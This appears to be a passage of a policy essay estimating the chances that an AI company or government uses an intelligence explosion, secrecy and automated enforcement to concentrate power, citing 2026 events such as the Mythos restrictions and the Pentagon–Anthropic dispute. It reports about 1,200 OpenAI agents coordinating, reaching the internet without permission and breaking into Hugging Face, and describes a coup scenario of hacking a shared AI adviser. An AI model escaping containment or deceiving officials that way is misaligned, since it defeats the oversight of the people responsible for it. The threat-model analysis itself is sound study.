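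A lead could also cause an intelligence explosion. 祁 argues that a better model is a better product and more useful for research, so a company with the best model can develop the next one faster. American companies are trying to stop rivals from distilling their models while increasingly using those models in their own research. If both trends continue, a lead that used to be a fairly steady number of months could become a lasting difference in research speed. 祁 acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence that this has happened.

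Close competition can push companies towards an explosion too. If a company's competitor has doubled its research speed with AI, the company will be under pressure to automate its own research, whereas a company with a comfortable lead could go more slowly. Explosions caused by this pressure would tend to begin with several companies close together, which lowers the probability of a large lead.

The chain rule holds regardless of the direction of causation, but the direction matters when something changes the lead. If rivals caught up, an estimator who thinks leads cause explosions should lower the probability of an explosion, while one who thinks competition causes them should raise it.

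## Why secrecy may accompany rapid progress

A company that is months ahead of its rivals can keep its best model to itself without losing customers to a better model. It may also want to do so if the model is dangerous or easy to copy. That wouldn't necessarily make the model secret, because the public might know what it can do and a large staff might use it every day.

### Withholding, hiding and limiting access

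An AI company can withhold a model from the public, hide what the model can do, or limit access to a few people inside the company. It can do any one of these without the others.

In August 2026, Anthropic had a model called Model 2 that it had disclosed but did not plan to release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models, and 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, describes what the company disclosed about this one. Staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. It solved 62.8 percent of a set of 449 research problems from Anthropic's own work, while the flagship model, Claude Mythos 5, solved 50.3 percent. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85 percent.

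Model 2 stopped counting as secret when the report came out, because far more than a few people could then use it or learn what it could do. Before then, perhaps only Anthropic's staff knew about it, so an estimator has to decide whether the staff of a large company count as a few people. They probably shouldn't in estimates of power concentration, since a chief executive planning a coup would have to hide the plan from most of them.

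Even after a company releases a model, the public could still not know what the internal version with the same name can do. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. An internal version may also be able to run code on the company's servers, launch training runs and direct other AI systems.

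Sometimes nobody knows what a new model can do. According to 吕, Anthropic's most concrete tests have become so easy for its models that they no longer measure further progress, so the company itself finds it harder to tell what its models can do. Insiders would still probably discover a new capability first, because they use the model first.

### How speed and a lead encourage secrecy

Dangerous capabilities give a company a good reason to restrict a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. It had restricted the release of Claude Mythos earlier in the year. CyberScoop reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) that the company had also limited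 employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei argued that more capable models need better safeguards. If capabilities improve within weeks but safeguards take months, a cautious company will have to withhold its models for longer.

A company loses less business by withholding a model when it has a larger lead over its rivals. Suppose it holds a model back for four months while its rivals release theirs immediately. If the nearest rival is one month behind, that rival will have the better product on the market for three of those months. If the nearest rival is seven months behind, the company gives up some sales but loses no customers to a better model. Withholding also prevents rivals from training their own models on the model's outputs (distillation), so it can preserve the company's lead.

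American companies' leads over one another are currently so short that a long delay could erase them. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called even six weeks "very substantial" because these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was still withholding models, so a company doesn't need a large lead to do so.

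Automated research could reduce the number of employees who see the strongest models at work. Forethought suggests that executives could demand exclusive access, citing security or productivity, and that AI could develop weapons without any human workers who might blow the whistle. In a hypothetical case where each insider independently has a 1 percent chance per year of exposing a project, a project with 1,000 insiders has almost no chance of staying secret for a year, while one with 20 has an 82 percent chance.

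The number of insiders matters less if their decisions depend on a common cause, such as the company's culture. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that nobody at the company would ever expose the project, and otherwise each insider has a 2 percent chance of doing so. Each insider's overall chance of exposing it is still 1 percent, but 1,000 insiders now have a 50 percent chance of keeping the secret, and 20 have an 83 percent chance. Reducing the number of insiders through automation therefore helps secrecy most when insiders would decide independently.

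Faster progress widens the gap that a given release delay creates between a company's internal AI and the public's, just as it enlarges a lead over a rival. If capability doubled every month, a four-month delay would leave the internal AI 16 times as capable as the public's. The same release schedule that makes little difference today could give insiders a very large advantage during an intelligence explosion.

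### Announced restraint

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic disclosed these measures publicly, so they are not concealment, but they differ in how they affect who holds power.

If a company delays training a more capable model, nobody has that model yet. If it trains the model but pauses release, its employees have a model that the public lacks. If it also limits internal use, even fewer people have the model, so a safety measure can create the narrow access that makes a coup easier.

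The waiting period reduces what insiders gain from a withheld model, since they can't immediately use it to build the next one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a 14-day wait throughout a takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. By contrast, the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These modeled estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that restrictions on internal use can matter more than when a company trains or sells a model.

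### Pressures to release and disclose

An unreleased model earns nothing directly, but an AI company may not have to sell its best model to stay in business. In data from the payments company Ramp, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 11.4 percent of model spending. 吕 explains that business customers were choosing models by price and performance for each kind of work, rather than spending mainly on the most advanced ones. A company could therefore sell older models while keeping a better one to itself, until rivals caught up with the older models.

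Investors give companies a reason to disclose the models they have. 吕 interprets Anthropic's disclosure of Model 2, shortly before its stock market listing, as a signal to investors that it was still at the frontier. But delaying a model's release needn't alarm investors. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent at the opening after it announced the November delay. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one day's trading and the announcement included other news.

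Cloud providers can see how much computing power a customer uses, and perhaps when it starts a large training run. They could therefore detect a major project without learning what the resulting model can do. A company that owns its data centers would have no cloud provider observing its usage.

Employees know more than outsiders, and some speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, addressed a protest outside its headquarters on the day of its market debut. Rumors can also spread without a named source. In late November, industry insiders were discussing claims that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption. Nolan reported that Anthropic hadn't confirmed them and that some experts thought they were overblown. Outsiders can use a rumor like this to decide what to investigate, but a court or legislature would need better evidence to act.

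Outside evaluators can provide such evidence. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. This makes it harder to hide a capability from everyone outside the company, but the company can still control what reaches the public, as when it removed from the October assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Amodei wrote of Anthropic's own reports in an earlier essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

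Accidents can also expose internal systems. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 AI agents inside OpenAI, which were supposed to be taking separate hacking tests, coordinated, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders then learned something about what the agents could do. Better containment would make such accidents rarer, which would be safer but would leave outsiders knowing less.

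### What the law requires

Kwon and Casper compared how California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's rules treated models used internally as of January 2026. The EU's rules consist of the AI Act and a code of practice that AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

| Subject | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks from internal use | Large developers must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks | Same as SB 53 | Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life |
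| Regular reports | Confidential risk summary every quarter | Same as SB 53 | High-level framework, with a detailed report only when a model goes on the market |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report at any stage of a model's life |

Both American laws shorten the deadline for reporting an incident to 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Of the two, only SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents. Only the RAISE Act makes large developers register with the state, but registration doesn't reveal what models they have.

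Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably applies to most of companies' internal use of AI, because it covers systems that a company puts into service for itself. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but using AI to speed up the development of commercial models shouldn't qualify. Even so, if a company used a model only internally, regulators would mainly receive a general description of its safety processes, without detailed test results.

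The American summaries don't have to include the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them. By comparison, the United States keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities. A proposed federal law would let regulators demand code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on deploying noncompliant models would apply only to models released outside the company.

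Fast progress would widen these gaps. Under both state laws, the company decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose between quarterly reports. During an intelligence explosion, an accurate quarterly summary could be badly out of date by the time a regulator read it.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules still either didn't adequately cover internal AI research or didn't specify what companies should measure. Federal efforts were mostly voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that month on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

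Information shared with the government may not reach the public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House hadn't published the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August. Confidential reports to the executive branch could help stop a coup by a company, but they wouldn't restrain a president who wanted to use the same AI to take power. To restrain a president, legislators, courts or independent evaluators would need access too.

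### Estimating P(secrecy | explosion and large lead)

Fast progress and a lead over competitors lead fairly directly to withholding models, because fast progress makes models more dangerous and a developer that is ahead loses less by waiting to release them. Hiding capabilities and limiting access to a few people depend more on disclosure rules, company policy and the intentions of the people in charge. But automated research can reduce the number of insiders even if no one intends to keep a secret.

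As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company has an 80 percent chance of withholding its strongest system for at least three months if there is an intelligence explosion and it has a large lead, and a 30 percent chance if progress is slower and rivals are close. If it withholds the system, the chance of secrecy is 55 percent under weak disclosure rules and 15 percent under strong ones.

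| Chance of secrecy in the invented example | Weak disclosure rules | Strong disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion and large lead | 44% | 12% |
| Slower progress and close rivals | 16.5% | 4.5% |

If weak and strong rules are equally likely, the chance of secrecy is 28 percent given an explosion and a large lead, and 10.5 percent given slower progress and close rivals. The dependence is positive, but secrecy is less likely with an explosion and strong rules than with slower progress and weak rules. The estimate would need adjusting if the rules depended on the speed of progress, for example because an explosion began before legislators could strengthen them. An estimator who counted every withheld model as secret would use 80 percent in the chain rule instead of 28.

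## How closely automated enforcement follows software progress

A company could build a large, secret lead in AI entirely within its data centers. To control a country, it would also need people to obey it or machines to replace those who refused.

On AXRP, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why even a general needs other people's cooperation. Soldiers don't want to kill one another, so during a coup they tend to back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain, for example by seizing the radio stations, or by announcing the coup to a meeting of senior officers and waiting to see if anyone objects. Taking power this way doesn't guarantee keeping it. One military government in Ghana became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one.

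Davidson thinks an American president would get little help from soldiers in a coup today, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots could replace these soldiers, and under current law it might be legal to program the robots simply to follow the president's orders. AI could likewise replace officials who refused to spy on the population and workers who went on strike.

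### Surveillance and armed force

Surveillance and censorship are mostly software, and phones, cameras and online accounts already collect much of the data they need. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labor, a leader could watch far more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents. In a hypothetical case where an officer needs 10 hours to review one person's records, checking a million people would occupy 5,000 officers for a year. AI that did this for a dollar a person would cost a million dollars.

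Armed force needs machines, factories and supply chains. Software can identify a dissident, but a person or a machine still has to make the arrest. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. But robots would need much better technology to match people at every task. Drones are further along. Activists say armed forces have already made limited use of drones that can strike targets independently in a few conflict zones (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

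An estimator should give surveillance and armed force separate probabilities, because a government that already has the data could start using better surveillance software within weeks.

### How a software explosion could speed up enforcement

AI could design weapons much faster than people can. Forethought expects that a single AI project could eventually do more intellectual work on military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade. If AI could also do physical work, robots could build the weapons factories. A government that feared falling behind a rival would then be under pressure to deploy the new weapons quickly, especially in a war, and might skip some of the usual safeguards.

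A group with far better hacking skills might not need to build its own armed machines, because it could take over some of a military's and disable others. The effect of an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how far the military has automated when it begins. A hacker would gain little from an army with a few hundred autonomous drones, but could gain enough force for a coup if machines had replaced half the army's soldiers.

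Hacking could also help a coup that relied on human soldiers rather than robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers use the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it so that it tells them all that the coup already has broad support. This would create the expectation of success that Singh considers essential.

### Production, testing and divided control

Faster design shortens only part of the process. In a hypothetical case, a new combat robot takes two years to design, one year to test and three years to produce in large numbers. If AI cut the design time to a month, the whole process would still take about four years. If AI also halved testing and production time, the process would take about two years. In either case, a seven-month software lead would run out long before the process was complete.

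Large-scale production is also hard to keep secret. Forethought acknowledges that building a military force today is slow and visible, so a government would notice a private army and shut it down. Full automation would leave no workers to blow the whistle, but factories would still need land, electricity and materials, which are hard to hide. Secrecy may therefore make a group less likely to succeed by armed force, unless it plans to hack machines that someone else has built.

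Militaries are also cautious. In the Forethought report, Davidson et al. expect them to vet AI systems carefully before buying them and to understand the importance of a sound chain of command. The report recommends that militaries also use several AI suppliers and make sure that no one person can direct enough machines to stage a coup.

This gives less protection if the systems share weaknesses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army has five kinds of armed machine and an attacker has a 40 percent chance of taking control of each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of controlling all five is about 1 percent. But if there is a 30 percent chance that all five share a flaw that lets the attacker take them over together, the chance of controlling all five rises to about 30 percent, even if the chance for each kind is still 40 percent.

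A large capability lead makes shared flaws more likely. If one company's AI is much better than any other at designing weapons, the army may use it to design most of them, and Forethought notes that rushed designs may reuse the same software. Variety protects an army best when the units an attacker doesn't control would actively resist. If they would stand aside, the attacker might need only one of the five kinds, and the shared flaw then lowers the chance of success from 92 to 68 percent.

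### Causes other than a software explosion

Armies want drones whether or not AI starts improving itself. In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the US military's scattered drone programs under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo sets October 1, 2027 as the target for the command to begin operating. Hegseth argued that cheap, mass-produced drones could defeat expensive older weapons, which doesn't depend on superhuman AI.

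The new Autonomous Warfare Command could make it easier for one person to control many armed machines, but the plans don't call for that. Its main purpose is fighting wars, and people operate many of today's unmanned systems. Creating the command requires legislation, although according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress doesn't act. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each military service will also set up its own component command. Control could remain divided if the services keep separate systems and officers who can refuse orders.

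International law is unlikely to limit autonomous weapons soon, so armies could deploy many more of them first. At UN talks in Geneva on November 21, 2026, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on these weapons by 2028 but didn't commit to binding rules. ABC News reports that the talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement, and that activists blamed the United States and Russia for weakening this one.

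Police forces and other government agencies have their own reasons to automate. A city that can't recruit enough officers might buy cameras and drones to save money, and a national government might automate its offices to provide better services. Even if neither intends repression, a later leader could use the same systems for it.

These other causes make automated enforcement more likely but weaken its link to a software explosion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explosion has a 20 percent chance of causing automated enforcement that wouldn't otherwise occur. If other causes have a 10 percent chance of producing it anyway, its total chance is 28 percent with an explosion and 10 percent without one, so an explosion nearly triples it. If other causes have a 50 percent chance, the totals are 60 and 50 percent, so an explosion raises the chance by only a fifth. Yet the chance of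 having both an explosion and automated enforcement is more than twice as high as in the first case.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

If machines replace people who could refuse orders, the companies that supply the AI might refuse instead. Anthropic tried this in 2026.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms always banned its use by the military for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, the Pentagon told the company to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

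On February 24, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though some agencies had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth banned military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time.

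Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had labeled it a supply-chain risk under two laws. On August 27, the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

But in the other case, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second label on September 25 by two votes to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's finding that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority". At a hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed how unpredictable AI is, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, however, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier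 than any other "black box" AI model, so the same concern would apply to every supplier.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

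### Whether suppliers can act as a check

The dispute shows that a supplier may refuse even when it stands to lose a lot, but that refusing may not achieve much. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in a contract. The company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, enforce the terms technically or shut the model down.

The government needs only one willing supplier. If four companies could do the work and each independently had a 50 percent chance of refusing (an invented figure), the chance that all four would refuse would be about 6 percent. Punishing one company could make the others less willing to refuse. If each company's chance of refusing fell to 20 percent, the chance of all four refusing would be below 0.2 percent. In January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so all its suppliers face the same demand.

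Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, replies that a company may turn down the military's business but shouldn't have a "private veto" over lawful operations once its AI is part of military systems. AFPI's concern also matters for power concentration, because a company that could prevent a president's coup by switching off an army's AI could also use that power in a coup of its own.

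A supplier has more leverage if it has a large capability lead, because the government can't easily replace it. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that the government might then try to compel the company rather than exclude it. Using several suppliers, as Forethought recommends, has a similar trade-off, making it harder for one company to control the army but easier for a president to do without any company that refuses.

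Refusals trained into a model could be a stronger check than contract terms, because they work even when the supplier can't see what the customer is doing. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A model trained to refuse illegal orders could obstruct a coup in the same way. But the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it, so officials could notice the refusals and choose a more compliant model.

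### Estimating P(automated enforcement | the other factors)

A software explosion is probably linked less strongly to automated enforcement than to a capability lead and secrecy, and its effect on enforcement probably comes later. Both differences are larger for armed force than for surveillance. The table gives invented probabilities that the leading group controls each kind of enforcement by a given time.

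| Kind of enforcement | Slower progress | Explosion, large lead and secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance and censorship within 2 years | 20% | 60% |
| Enough armed machines within 2 years | 4% | 8% |
| Enough armed machines within 10 years | 30% | 45% |

The right figure for the chain rule depends on how the estimator defines automated enforcement and how long the group has to act. If the group needs armed machines before a two-year lead runs out, the figure is 8 percent, even though a software explosion doubles the chance. An estimator who used the 60 percent figure for surveillance instead would get a joint probability more than seven times as high.

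The link between software progress and automated enforcement would look stronger if AI let a newly designed weapon reach widespread use in months instead of years, if companies were already making general-purpose robots by the million, or if an army ran most of its armed machines on one company's software. It would look weaker if armies kept separate suppliers and chains of command, or if binding rules required a person to approve each use of force. An early sign will be whether the services' component commands keep control of their own drones once the Autonomous Warfare Command begins operating.

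## Visible capability jumps and government intervention

Most of the links described so far are positive, in that a software explosion makes a large lead, secrecy and automated enforcement more likely. The main argument for negative dependence is that a capability jump big enough to give one company a dangerous edge would also alarm the government, which would step in before the company could use that edge. A company with a modest lead might escape attention, so the chance of a company keeping control of its own AI could fall as its lead grows.

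Government intervention will protect people only if officials learn of the capability jump and act while the company's lead still matters. They must also restrict what the company itself can do, not only what its customers can do, and refrain from using the AI to take power themselves. The US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026 is the best evidence so far on whether officials would do this.

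### From the release of Mythos to the June directive

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave it to about 50 companies through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they, including some that run critical infrastructure, could fix their own flaws first.

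Until then, the Trump administration had opposed most AI regulation. But by early May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the White House was resisting Anthropic's plan to extend access to 120 companies. Officials cited security and worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both them and government users, which Anthropic denied. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that AI companies were cooperating partly to avoid harsher measures.

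In late May, the White House abruptly postponed signing an order on reviewing new AI models, Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer's other partners got it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows 30 days.

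The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are good enough at hacking to need this review, using classified tests. Participation is voluntary, and developers that take part work with the government to select the partners who get the model next. The order explicitly bars its use to create a mandatory licensing system.

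Three days later, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers military and intelligence uses of AI. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

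On June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went only to trusted Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was open to the public. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

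The government let about 100 American organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### What alarmed the government

Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried to reproduce that code with eight other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and succeeded with all eight. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's letter contained no details of a greater danger.

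The public evidence therefore doesn't suggest that officials acted because they had found a large capability lead. Perhaps they have a low threshold for acting, in which case a real jump would get their attention. Or perhaps their response depends on who warns them. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concerns with the White House. A less prominent person with the same evidence might not have persuaded officials to act.

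The order was meant to stop foreigners from misusing the models rather than to limit Anthropic's power. By Anthropic's account, it did not stop the company's American employees from using Mythos 5 or training its successor. While the controls lasted, they widened the gap between people inside the company and everyone else. Controls like these would do little to prevent a coup by a company's own executives.

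### If the jump is hidden

Officials could react to Mythos because Anthropic had announced it, and Amazon's researchers could test Fable 5 because they had access to it. If a company used a stronger model only for its own research, no customer could warn others about it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) warn in *The Next Mythos Moments* that a government that improvises its response will regulate what it happens to notice and miss anything developers conceal.

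The prospect of intervention could also make companies more secretive. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that if a company discovered dangerous biological capabilities in its next model, its executives might hesitate to tell an administration that had just shut down a competitor's product. An estimator who expects the state to restrict companies with visible leads should therefore also raise the probability that a company with a large lead hides it.

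Anthropic responded to the June order by promising the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff to help test them. But these tests are meant to happen before a broad release, so the promise may not cover a model that the company does not plan to release.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

It's hard to tell how much the government was responding to capability, because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In May, Platformer described one set of officials working to phase out Anthropic's models while another worked to give agencies more access to them. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.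 The order may have been partly a reaction to his resistance.

The government's treatment of OpenAI suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, OpenAI announced on June 26 that it would initially limit access to its GPT-5.6 models after talks with officials. DW reports that the government had asked for this. However, that request came before OpenAI's release, while Anthropic received a binding order after its own. The two cases also aren't independent evidence, because both grew out of the alarm over Mythos.

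If political relations affect the government's response, a company on good terms with the president is less likely to face intervention, and such a company could also help the president take power. Anyone who used Anthropic's experience to judge how the government would treat a friendly company would probably overestimate how much protection intervention would provide.

### How fast and how long

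The government can act quickly once it is alarmed. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) dates both Amazon's warning to senior officials and the order to June 12. General rules took longer. Officials were already discussing pre-release reviews in early May but didn't finish the voluntary testing framework until August. Late in an intelligence explosion, when software quality might double every few weeks, the government could still issue an emergency order in time, but probably not a new set of rules.

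The controls were short-lived partly because Anthropic addressed the stated problem by training a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The controls also hurt the government and its allies. The NSA was using Mythos and was among the users affected. Companies that wanted to test their own software lost a valuable tool, while Chinese open models were beginning to show similar hacking skills.

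Keeping a leading model switched off will become harder as governments and armies rely more on AI. A government that can't do without a model has a strong reason to leave it running and take more control over it.

### Soft nationalization

Soft nationalization means growing state control over AI companies without state ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how it might advance in the United States. First, the government gets more information through reporting rules and model tests. Next, it gets a say over who can use risky models and when companies can release them. Companies then begin classified development, and the government directs some of their computing capacity. Outright seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

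The June 2 order mainly gives the government information, while the June 12 directive gave it control over who could use a model. The essay identifies four triggers that could push the government towards directing development or even seizing a company:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its developer admits that a general release would be unsafe.
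- Regulators learn too late about a major training run, capability jump or deployment, or can't evaluate it independently.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models and demands assured access and the right to override the developer.
- A foreign development threatens the American advantage, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a rival's military use of frontier AI.

A software intelligence explosion could set off several of these triggers at once, because automated research is itself one of the thresholds and progress inside the company could get ahead of what regulators know. An estimator therefore shouldn't treat the four triggers as independent chances that the government will intervene.

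Hiding its progress might not protect a company from intervention, because learning about that progress too late could itself prompt regulators to act. If officials discovered the concealment, they might respond more harshly than they would have to an open announcement. For the intervention to work, however, they would have to discover it before the company had used its lead.

According to the essay, a sudden government takeover is unlikely. It would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property, antitrust and the Constitution that would be hard to resolve quickly. Buying OpenAI at its March valuation of $852 billion and Anthropic at its May valuation of $965 billion would also have cost about $1.8 trillion. The government can get much of what it wants more cheaply by treating AI companies like weapons manufacturers, which stay privately owned but do classified work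 and give the government priority in a crisis.

China's government has even less need to seize AI companies. It can already steer them through party channels, cybersecurity reviews, model registration and the allocation of computing power, and a takeover might drive away the researchers who make a company valuable. A capability jump at a Chinese company would therefore increase state control less than one at an American company would. The state's existing control makes a coup by the company less likely, but it gives China's leaders an easier path to exclusive access.

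### Public stakes and calls for nationalization

On June 5, Trump spoke favorably of a "partnership" with AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, interprets this as support for partial government ownership. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalization, according to Ma (2026) in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*.

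OpenAI then suggested that each leading American AI developer contribute 5 percent of its shares to a public fund. Tom's Hardware valued OpenAI's contribution at about $42.6 billion and compared the plan to Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. The talks were at an early stage in July, and a deal might have needed an act of Congress. Anthropic and the White House hadn't discussed a government stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

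No deal appears to have followed by early December, but some writers had called for the stronger step of nationalization. In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) argued that public ownership could align AI with democratic values instead of profit. In October, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) went further, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own.

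A small public stake would spread money more than control, since everyone could receive a dividend but 5 percent of the votes would rarely decide anything. Special voting rights could give a small stake more control. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites the "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the government veto plant closures and some other business decisions. A similar share in an AI company could give the White House influence over research and releases.

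A stake could also create a conflict of interest. When OpenAI made its offer, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). A company in that position might offer shares to win approval, or officials might delay approval to get shares. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues against any such stake because officials would end up choosing which companies and technologies deserve support. The think tank counts even small stakes as soft nationalization, a broader use of the term than the one above.

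### Whether intervention spreads power or moves it

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access to advanced models concentrates power in a few companies and government agencies. The public then depends on them, and officials can use the restrictions to punish companies they dislike. The restrictions may also achieve little, because open models are only an estimated six to nine months behind the frontier and would soon have the same dangerous capabilities. The think tank would rather the government supported open models and helped organizations fix software flaws faster. It accepts that temporary restrictions may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind.

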